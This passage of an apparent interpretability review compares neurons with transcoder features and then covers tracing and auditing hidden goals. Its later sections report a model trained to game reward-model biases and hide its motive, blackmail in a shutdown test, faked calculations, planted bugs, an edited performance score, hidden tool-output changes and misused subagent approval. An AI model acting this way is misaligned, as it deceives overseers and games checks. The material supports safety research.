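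With this tool, Shone and Dunlap answer three common objections to using neurons. The first is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Later layers therefore seldom receive a confusing signal, even from a neuron with several triggers.

Another objection is that a concept's representation seems to change between layers, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is encouraging for tracing because the dot product of one neuron's output vector with a later neuron's input weights is easier to interpret if the vector means the same thing in the layers between them. This dot product is the equivalent of a virtual weight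 between transcoder features.

The last objection, from *Fact Finding*, is that facts are spread over too many neurons to follow. Shone and Dunlap confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they still consider facts readable, because the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

This conflicts less directly with Google DeepMind's result than it may seem, because Google DeepMind's team wanted to know how neurons recognise the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan". Researchers can tell from a neuron's output that it writes "basketball" without being able to explain which names activate it and why. Similarly, the John neuron's output has one meaning, but tracing its inputs should lead to computer security on one prompt and to the Bible on the other. Researchers need something like Goodfire's modes to describe those inputs.

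### More neurons in larger models

The result that 320 of 4,096 neurons are nearly enough comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the experiment on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9%, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many each model had to keep.

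Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed on each token rises steeply. The same happens in all four families of dense models, meaning models without experts:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
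|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers make it hard to read everything a model does on a token. By comparison, the largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token, although it reproduced the MLP layers much less exactly. The agreement circuit in Llama shows that a single decision can involve far fewer neurons. The number of neurons is therefore more of an obstacle to a complete account of a model than to tracing one behaviour a researcher has already chosen.

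The study also qualifies Goodfire's own figure. Goodfire's test left intact a "shared expert" that is active on every token. If its neurons are counted, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12% with the same limit on the rise in loss.

The neurons in experts look unusually selective, but each expert sees only the tokens that the router sends it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. A trace that stops at a neuron's input weights would miss part of the reason it fired, because the router had already sent the token to that expert. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where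 the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the effect could be smaller there.

None of this refutes the 90% estimate, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and each neuron could still have one clear job. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that claim.

### Unusual text

The results may also depend on which text the researchers use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability is supposed to help with new and unexpected behaviour, so a description of a neuron should be judged by how well it predicts what happens in unfamiliar situations. The post lists several kinds of text on which it would like to see Goodfire's methods tested:

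- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random strings of words
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training

The post contains no experiment, but other work gives reasons to take it seriously. For example, error nodes made the attribution graph for the scrambled malware request nearly useless. Tracing through neurons avoids this failure because it leaves no error term. It could still fail if unusual text produces many moderate activations that no description covers, or triggers modes too rare to have appeared in the sample.

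Such a failure would barely change the average loss. If 1 token in 1,000 came from jailbreaks, and those tokens started with the same loss as the rest, doubling their loss would raise the average by about 0.1%. A more direct test would be to remove the weak activations only on jailbreaks and check whether the model still refuses or complies as before.

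## Do learned features match what the MLP computes?

Neurons are part of the model itself, whereas a transcoder is a substitute for the MLP. If the transcoder reaches the right outputs by different steps, tracing the inputs to its features may turn up combinations that the model never makes.

### The right outputs by other steps

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The original layer takes the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder that learns from random inputs finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, unusually common, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds

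$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. The original layer has no special response to $p$, but the sparsity penalty rewards the transcoder for handling $p$ with one active feature instead of three.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, this feature is exactly right on $p$ and wrong nearby:

| First three inputs | Original layer | Memorised feature alone |
|---|---|---|
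| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

A trace on $p$ would credit each output to all three inputs, although in the original layer each output depends on only one.

Olah points out that a transcoder has limited room for such shortcuts, because it copies a single layer and has only one nonlinearity. But even a copy with the same architecture can learn different neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated MLP layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, with the same number of neurons. The copy explained 97.7% of the variance in the output, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it. In a copy with a quarter as many neurons, only 6.3% did. That smaller copy had no match for a neuron that fires on opening brackets in asides.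 Instead, its neurons for dashes, commas and digits together pushed the output in roughly the right direction.

### Checking the substitute

Researchers have three main ways to look for such differences:

- They compare Jacobians. If the substitute works like the original layer, a small change in the input should change both outputs in the same way.
- They train a second substitute from a different random start (or "seed") and check which features recur.
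- They remove a feature's contribution from the original model and measure what changes.

For a transcoder, the Jacobian is a sum over the active features, and its agreement with the original is a cosine similarity between the two matrices:

$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},\, J_{\text{TC}}\rangle}{\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert\,\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert}.$$

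Here $e_i$ and $d_i$ are a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. In the first three dimensions of the example above, the original layer's Jacobian at $p$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's has ones everywhere. Their agreement is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3)$, or about 0.58. When Olah penalised mismatched Jacobians during training, the memorised feature disappeared.

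Even a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the other things. A transcoder that leaves out the small components is arguably working as intended.

The other two checks also have limits. Training on the same data favours memorising $p$ in every transcoder, so that feature would probably recur from any random start. Removing a feature still can't test which inputs it reads.

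### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. When they built attribution graphs for the same model from transcoder features and from neurons, many features seemed to correspond to a neuron with similar activating texts, effects and connections.

They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder vector points roughly the way one neuron reads and its decoder vector points roughly the way the same neuron writes. The cutoff is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 on both sides. A gated neuron has two input vectors, so they first had to find a single direction that it reads. When the gate is well open, the activation is close to $g\,u$, the product of the neuron's two readings, and its gradient is

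$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{in}}.$$

If the two readings are about equally large, this points along $w_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Each neuron therefore has two directions to compare with, one for each sign of its activation.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as other features. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, with the cutoff at 0.6, they account for most of the activity:

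| Model | Share of all features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The lower cutoff of 0.5 is generous. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's activation is a very good predictor of when a matching feature fires if their encoder similarity is above 0.7, but a poor one if it is between 0.5 and 0.7. With the 0.7 cutoff, the share of activations averaged over the second half of each Gemma 3 model is between 43% and 59%, which is still high for a method meant to improve on neurons.

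The Jacobians suggest that the neuron features account for most of the transcoder's agreement with the original layer. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's agreement was about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. In the later layers of several Gemma models, keeping an equal number of the strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

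This is a serious result for anyone who relies on traces through the other features, but the test covers only very small changes to the input. It also gives a barely active feature as much weight as a strongly active one, because a transcoder feature's derivative is the same in both cases. A feature that has little effect on the Jacobian could still supply an important part of the output.

### Features that depend on the random start

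Researchers first studied whether features recur across training runs in SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

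Some unmatched features look meaningful. For example, one fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the feature paired with it in another SAE fires on characters inside longer words. So a feature with a convincing description may not appear in another training run.

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. These were TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. The last column below is the difference between the two before it:

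| Features in each transcoder | Recurring features | Recurring neuron features | Other recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

The dictionary grows about 32-fold, but the number of recurring features only a little more than doubles, to close to 20,480, twice the number of neurons in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that making transcoders wider is unlikely to produce many more dependable features. But the number of recurring features that don't copy a neuron (last column) increases about fivefold, which is more encouraging for transcoders.

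The type of transcoder matters even more. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 recurring features, of which at most 13,000 could be neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix and can't yet explain it. The claim that only neuron features recur is therefore limited to TopK transcoders. Gemma Scope, the open collection from Google DeepMind that supplied six of the 13 transcoders, uses JumpReLU.

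One reason for the difference is that many TopK features hardly move during training. The encoders of features that don't copy a neuron had a median similarity of 0.48 with their random starting vectors, while two unrelated vectors in this model's 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Features that copy a neuron had almost no similarity left to their starting vectors. The same was true of most active features in a JumpReLU transcoder, whether or not they copied a neuron.

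Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized the encoders with the neurons' reading directions instead of random ones. The share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, while the transcoder copied the layer about as well as before. So very different encoders can copy the layer about equally well. This is a problem for tracing in particular, because the encoder vector determines which earlier features get credit for activating a transcoder feature.

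A feature that does not recur across training runs may still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Features that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs together covered much the same lower-dimensional subspace of the stream in every run. Each run seems to divide that subspace into features differently.

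The unstable features were also more often lexical. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while they mentioned a "phrase" for 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. If transcoders behave similarly, the choice of features is most arbitrary for the word fragments at the start of a trace.

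### Addition as a lookup table

Transcoders can also make a simple computation look complicated. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that transcoders at Anthropic had split addition into features for single sums, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. Covering every pair of final digits this way takes up to 100 features. The description is accurate in a sense, but other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can handle many sums.

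Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle. Adding 9 then moves every digit back by one step, so a single rotation gives the correct last digit of the sum for all ten starting digits. Ten rotations, one for each digit added, could replace the 100 lookup features.

Lindsey and colleagues propose a substitute that can express this, called a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT):

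$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

Each $e_t$ determines whether transform $t$ is active, as an encoder vector does for a transcoder feature. An active transcoder feature writes a fixed vector, but an active transform multiplies the whole input by a matrix $U_tV_t$, so its output varies with the input.

With the same number of active units, the smallest MOLTs had lower errors on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On Anthropic's 18-layer research model, MOLTs' Jacobians also matched the original MLP's more closely than transcoders' Jacobians did. Part of this advantage comes from the design, since the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its number of active features. More worryingly, larger transcoders appeared to match the MLP's Jacobian less well than smaller ones.

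MOLTs are harder to understand, though. They need SAEs on both sides to supply the features they transform, and interference makes the fixed weights between those features hard to interpret. In attribution graphs, many connections seemed to run through transforms that select for words like "is" or "Assistant", for no clear reason. Lindsey and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

Shabalin and Piotrowski approached addition from the neuron side. Feucht and colleagues had traced it in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, many of which respond periodically to the numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the stream, found 87, and subtracted their contributions in the original model:

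| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 transcoder features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that closely match a neuron's output | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

They regard the 24 features as artefacts of incomplete training, because removing these alone has no effect. But removing them together with the other 63 causes a further drop of 45 percentage points, so their output seems to matter once the main features are gone. The two groups may be partly redundant. The experiment suggests that the neuron features are important, but it doesn't show that the rest do nothing.

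### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many later layers, have a further weakness. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated it with a network they had built by hand. Its four inputs, $a$ to $d$, are each 1 or −1. It checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, which takes two MLP layers:

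1. Four neurons in the first layer, such as $\text{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, detect the differences. Each outputs 1 or 0.
2. One neuron in the second layer adds these up and subtracts 1. It fires only if both pairs differ.

An ordinary transcoder for each layer recovered the two steps. The cross-layer transcoder matched the outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A reader of this graph would conclude that the network works in one step, but the real network can't produce the answer if the connection between its two layers is cut.

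The training objective encourages this. The usual sparsity penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas the lengths for four separate features would add up to 4. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer separately. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this change did little to even out the number of active features per layer.

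Language models show signs of the same problem. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, but ordinary transcoders trained in the same way showed no such imbalance. The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence. With ordinary transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs helped to predict "sell". Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder's graph had no equivalent features, and the recitation looked like pure memorisation.

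The steering result makes it hard to believe that the verb features play no part, though the cross-layer graph may be partly right, since nobody knows the true circuit. Leaving out such features is probably the most damaging kind of error for research on how abstract features arise, because they are the steps between the words and the result. The graph in which Copenhagen features seemed to produce the later effects of Denmark features could be another example. Shabalin and Piotrowski add indirect evidence from two open cross-layer transcoders, in which the less a feature resembled any neuron, the more it tended to write to later layers.

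### Removing single-word features

Features for single words are the simplest to test by ablation, since it is clear what they should represent. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied such features in SAEs for six models. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's logit for that word. They compared this change with the effect of removing other features of similar strength.

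Removing a feature lowered the word's logit significantly more than the comparison did in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE type and layer. The effect depends strongly on depth. With Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, which reduces the word's odds by about 2% and 23%. "Causally necessary" is therefore a strong description of the early effect. However, the early removals caused about seven times as much disruption in the layers that followed, as we would expect if later layers use early lexical features as inputs.

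Cho and colleagues chose features whose decoder vectors point towards a word's embedding. Removing such a vector might lower that word's logit almost automatically, particularly near the output. They therefore also compared these features with others that had similar alignment, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

They also found that the results depend on the SAE. After a removal, the word's rank stayed within twice its original value for 62–71% of features in Gemma Scope SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, but for 96–98% in Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model. Both the SAEs and the models differ in this comparison, but even for the same words in the same Gemma models, two types of SAE gave features with significantly different effects. The feature found for a word therefore depends partly on the SAE, even in the easiest case.

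### Where words first combine

Most of the evidence in favour of neurons comes from late layers, whereas models first combine words in early ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how many of the features in attribution graphs are neuron features in each third of a model, keeping the 25 most influential features per token:

| Model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 29% | 56% |
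| Gemma 3 12B | 16% | 37% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 30% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 22% | 63% | 53% |

So in the early layers, most of what a transcoder trace shows has no close equivalent among the neurons. Either transcoders reveal something that individual neurons don't, or those parts of the trace are unreliable.

The best evidence that they reveal something comes from a test on 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected texts with both words together and texts with only one of them. In the first six layers, they looked for the single unit that best told these apart. Then they checked whether the text that activates this unit most strongly in a large sample actually contains the pair:

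| Model | Units | Pairs confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Plain TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka TopK transcoder | 21.7% |

(In Matryoshka training, a randomly sized first part of the dictionary has to copy the layer by itself.) Eight neurons together usually separate a pair from its near misses almost perfectly, much as three neurons did for "social security" in the Pythia models, but each neuron fires more strongly on something other than the pair.

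It is still unclear whether the model itself treats such a pair as a unit. A common pair recurs, like the vector $p$ in Olah's example, so a transcoder can use fewer active features by giving the pair its own feature, whether or not the model treats it as a unit. The Qwen results are consistent with this possibility. The two transcoders differ only in training method and separate the pairs about equally well, but one has a matching feature eight times as often as the other.

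However, models do have to respond to some combinations, such as athletes' names in Pythia 2.8B. They could do this through overlapping groups of neurons, without any direction that represents a single name or pair. Researchers could test this by adding or removing a pair's direction in the original model and checking whether later layers respond as if only that pair had appeared or disappeared.

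A case from a later layer shows what a transcoder might add. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active on that word:

| Neuron | Activation | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | 8.0 | Various colours and the word "color" |
| 5039 | 5.3 | "Red", but also "transparent" and "visible" |
| 10102 | 1.4 | "Red", "ted" and "teddy" |

None of these neurons means "red" by itself. A TopK transcoder for this layer has features whose strongest activations are all on the word "red". One of these features has a decoder vector close to 0.68 times the output of neuron 5039 plus 0.38 times that of neuron 7405, with small amounts of two others. This makes sense because the colour neuron rules out "transparent". Later layers receive the sum of the neurons' outputs, so they could well read "red" from it. But the Gemma Scope transcoder, which did well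 on word pairs, had only neuron features at this point in the graph, and the one for neuron 5039 was as mixed as the neuron itself.

Transcoders also reproduce a layer's output much better than a few dozen neurons do. Keeping only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave an error larger than the variance of the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to train an extra linear map to correct this, so their method, like a transcoder, partly replaces the layer's computation with a trained approximation. With this map, the neurons still reconstructed the output less accurately than a transcoder, but they kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of the detail that transcoders capture therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. In attribution graphs, however, Gemma Scope transcoders leave less of the influence unexplained than an equal number of neurons.

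Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they measured faithfulness only through Jacobians, not through larger interventions, and that nearly all the transcoders they tested copy one layer at a time. They also note that they compared neurons with transcoders only in base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. We can't tell from these results whether a feature created by that training is more likely to be a neuron feature or not.

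## Tracing a goal that researchers planted

The further training that turns a base model into an assistant is a likely stage for a hidden goal to form, because it rewards the model for how it acts and not only for predicting text. Researchers looking for such a goal have to decide what would count as success, since "finding a hidden goal" can mean three quite different things.

### What would count as finding a goal

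Suppose training has left an assistant with a preference for one airline. A researcher might find a feature for this airline that fires on its advertisements, news about it and complaints about lost luggage. Any model trained on enough text about the airline could have such a feature, whether or not it recommends the airline to users.

The researcher might instead find a feature that is active whenever the assistant recommends the airline. That is more suspicious, but the feature might only help produce the airline's name, as the "say Austin" features did for Austin. It could also be a side effect that no later part of the model uses.

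A goal in the full sense would steer behaviour across situations. The assistant would favour the airline whether users ask about flights, trains, refunds or where to go on holiday. Removing the goal would weaken all these tendencies together.

Tracing a feature's inputs is most useful for recognising when the feature represents only a concept, not a goal. If its main inputs are the airline's name and words about luggage, it probably just represents the airline. If it is active on a question about cooking, and its inputs are features for being an assistant in a chat, the question's topic can't explain why it is active, and training has probably tied it to the assistant's role. But inputs can't show that a feature affects the model's choices. To test that, researchers have to suppress the feature in many situations and check whether the choices change.

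A trace could miss a goal entirely if the goal has no feature of its own. For example, if twenty features each add 0.1 to the logit of the airline's name, together they multiply its odds by about 7.4, but each one alone raises the odds by only about 10%. Pruning could therefore remove all twenty from an attribution graph. Even if they stayed in the graph, perhaps none of them would look like a preference for an airline.

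The goal could also influence the model's recommendation through attention. If the attention heads attend only to the airline's entry in a list of flights, a graph that holds attention fixed will trace the recommendation back to that entry, which gives no sign of the goal.

Agents that work for hours are also harder to trace, because a graph explains only one token. An agent might write a plan early on and reread it before each later step. A trace from a later step would end at the plan's words, without explaining why the agent wrote them.

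### A model trained to please its graders

Lindsey and colleagues had a much easier task because they already knew the goal they were looking for. They studied a model that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit mistakes in its grading. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network called a reward model scores the assistant's answers by imitating human judgements. If the reward model has biases, an assistant that learns about them can get high scores without giving good answers.

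Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, for example, and to poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and held out others for testing. During this training they also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so that it would hide its motive when asked.

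The model also became more likely to exploit the held-back biases and new ones that the researchers described only in the prompt. It had therefore learned a general strategy for getting high scores from reward models, which comes close to a goal in the full sense.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text, which included the invented documents but no chats. One feature clearly represented the biases from the fictional study. On ordinary text, it fired almost only where the study or its biases came up.

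They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as chats between a human and an assistant, and the feature fired on all of them. When they removed the chat format but kept the words, it fired on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Poems are the subject of one of the biases. Five other features that seemed related to the biases fired on 19% to 100% of the chats, but on at most 3% of the same texts without the format.

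This is unusually clean evidence about a feature's inputs, because the two sets of prompts differ only in the chat format. The attribution graphs for biased answers support it, since the bias features in them got their input mainly from features for the chat format and for AI. So the lexical inputs are the few tokens that mark who is speaking, and they activate an abstract concept that has no obvious connection to their meaning. Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning probably created this link because it was the simplest way to make the assistant pursue the goal.

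The chat format alone seems to be enough to activate the bias features, whereas the Michael Jordan neuron needs a combination of conditions. In the first example, a user asks for a one-line poem, and the model finishes it and then adds a rhyme about the poem. Lindsey and colleagues built the graph for "And", the first word of this addition. Later in the graph, the bias features and a group of poetry features together activate features for adding something to a finished text, and these promote "And now".

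They made similar graphs for a list of law schools, after which the model abruptly tells the user to call the emergency number 911 or to vote, and for a question about the best ingredient for soup. In each case they also suppressed the bias features:

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normal model | Bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Advising a call to 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
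| Encouraging the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Best soup ingredient, in one word | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The first two rows are the most important because no reward taught the model these behaviours. The same features affect its responses involving poems, law schools and soup, which is fairly strong evidence that a goal steers the model across situations. Three situations are still a small sample, and the law school percentages come from only 50 sampled answers.

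The table simplifies the soup example. In the example's graph, the path through the bias features is weak, and stronger paths lead directly to "chocolate" from features for herbs and other ordinary parts of recipes. Training apparently gave the model both a general goal and a tendency to mention chocolate that mostly doesn't depend on that goal. A researcher who found only the bias features would underestimate how often the model could mention chocolate without them.

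All of this depended on knowing the goal beforehand. The main bias feature was easy to label because it fired on documents that researchers had written about the fictional study. If a goal arose by itself, the training data might contain no text that describes it. The top texts for the five related features were harder to interpret. Because the transcoder's training text contained no chats, the graphs inevitably represented the goal in terms of concepts from pretraining.

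Lindsey and colleagues don't recommend relying on the method for audits yet. They think it would quite likely miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Auditors who didn't know the goal

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could discover the goal in a blind auditing game. Four teams looked for worrying behaviour in the model and its causes, without knowing the goal or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and they found the goal using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the goal. The United Nations University describes the model's ability to conceal its objective as a significant challenge for detection.

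The result shows that access makes a large difference, but it doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. The teams that could use SAEs also had the training data, which contained the documents about the fictional study. Anyone who found those documents had nearly solved the problem. An SAE can help find them, because a feature that is unexpectedly active in a chat will also fire on the documents that explain it. But a text search for "chocolate" and "recipes" could also find them. To separate the effects of the SAEs and the data, the experiment would need to give some teams each one without the other.

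Anthropic later built a similar model from an open Llama model, so outside researchers could practise on it. Simple methods that use only prompts and answers failed to uncover the objective. An SAE feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases, even though the SAE came from the base Llama model. Anthropic didn't run another auditing game and says it is unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

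Even a helpful SAE feature wouldn't have shown the auditors what activated it. Attribution graphs for the original model did show what activated its features, but by then everyone involved already knew the planted goal.

### Goals that last for one answer

Attribution graphs have had some success in tracing goals that nobody planted, though these are goals in a much smaller sense. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it ends the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

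The token "it" activates features for rhyming with "it", and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", two words the model could plan to end the line with. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did both at the line break. They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

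The other example is more relevant to safety because the model's text is misleading. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't do without a calculator. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that makes the final answer 4.

In the graph, the inputs to this 0.8 include features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for dividing by 5. The model had worked backwards from that answer. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's output away from 0.8. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model actually calculating the root of 64.

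The trace showed where the number came from, which the model's written reasoning didn't. But the researchers could also show this dependence without the trace. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one, while on the square root problem it still got 8. The graph's main advantage over this test was that it showed the intermediate step of dividing by 5. It couldn't show why the model used the hint at all, because that depends on attention.

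A planned rhyme and a target number both shape what the model writes before it reaches them, so it seems fair to call them goals. But they come from the prompt and last for one answer, and we can learn little from them about a preference that persists across conversations.

### Reading without tracing

More recent audits have examined what a model represents without tracing how the model computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this with the J-lens, which lists the words that a residual-stream vector makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers applied it to six cases from audits of Anthropic's production models.

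The best-tested case is a blackmail scenario like the one used on the "desperation" features. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads company emails showing that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model has written anything, the top words include "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" as it reads about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the announcement of the shutdown. But "fake" and "fictional" also appear early on, which suggests that the model recognises the situation as a test.

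To find out whether this recognition affects its behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words from the stream. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each:

| | Normal model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model refused in most of the altered runs too, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong. So suspecting a test is one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one. Neither the text nor the readings could have shown this without an intervention.

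In another case, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its answer and reported made-up research progress. The J-lens gave words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" on the false results, so the model apparently took them for an attempt to manipulate it.

The remaining four cases come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

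| What the model did | Notable words in the readings |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in some code, so inserted one and presented it as a discovery | "Panic" as it changed its approach, then "fake" |
| Edited the file with its performance score instead of improving the system | "Manipulation" and "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value and didn't mention it | "Hiding" before the output arrived, "secret" after it |
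| Had a subagent approve an action and used the approval as if a person had given it | "Fake", "fraud" and "unsafe" |

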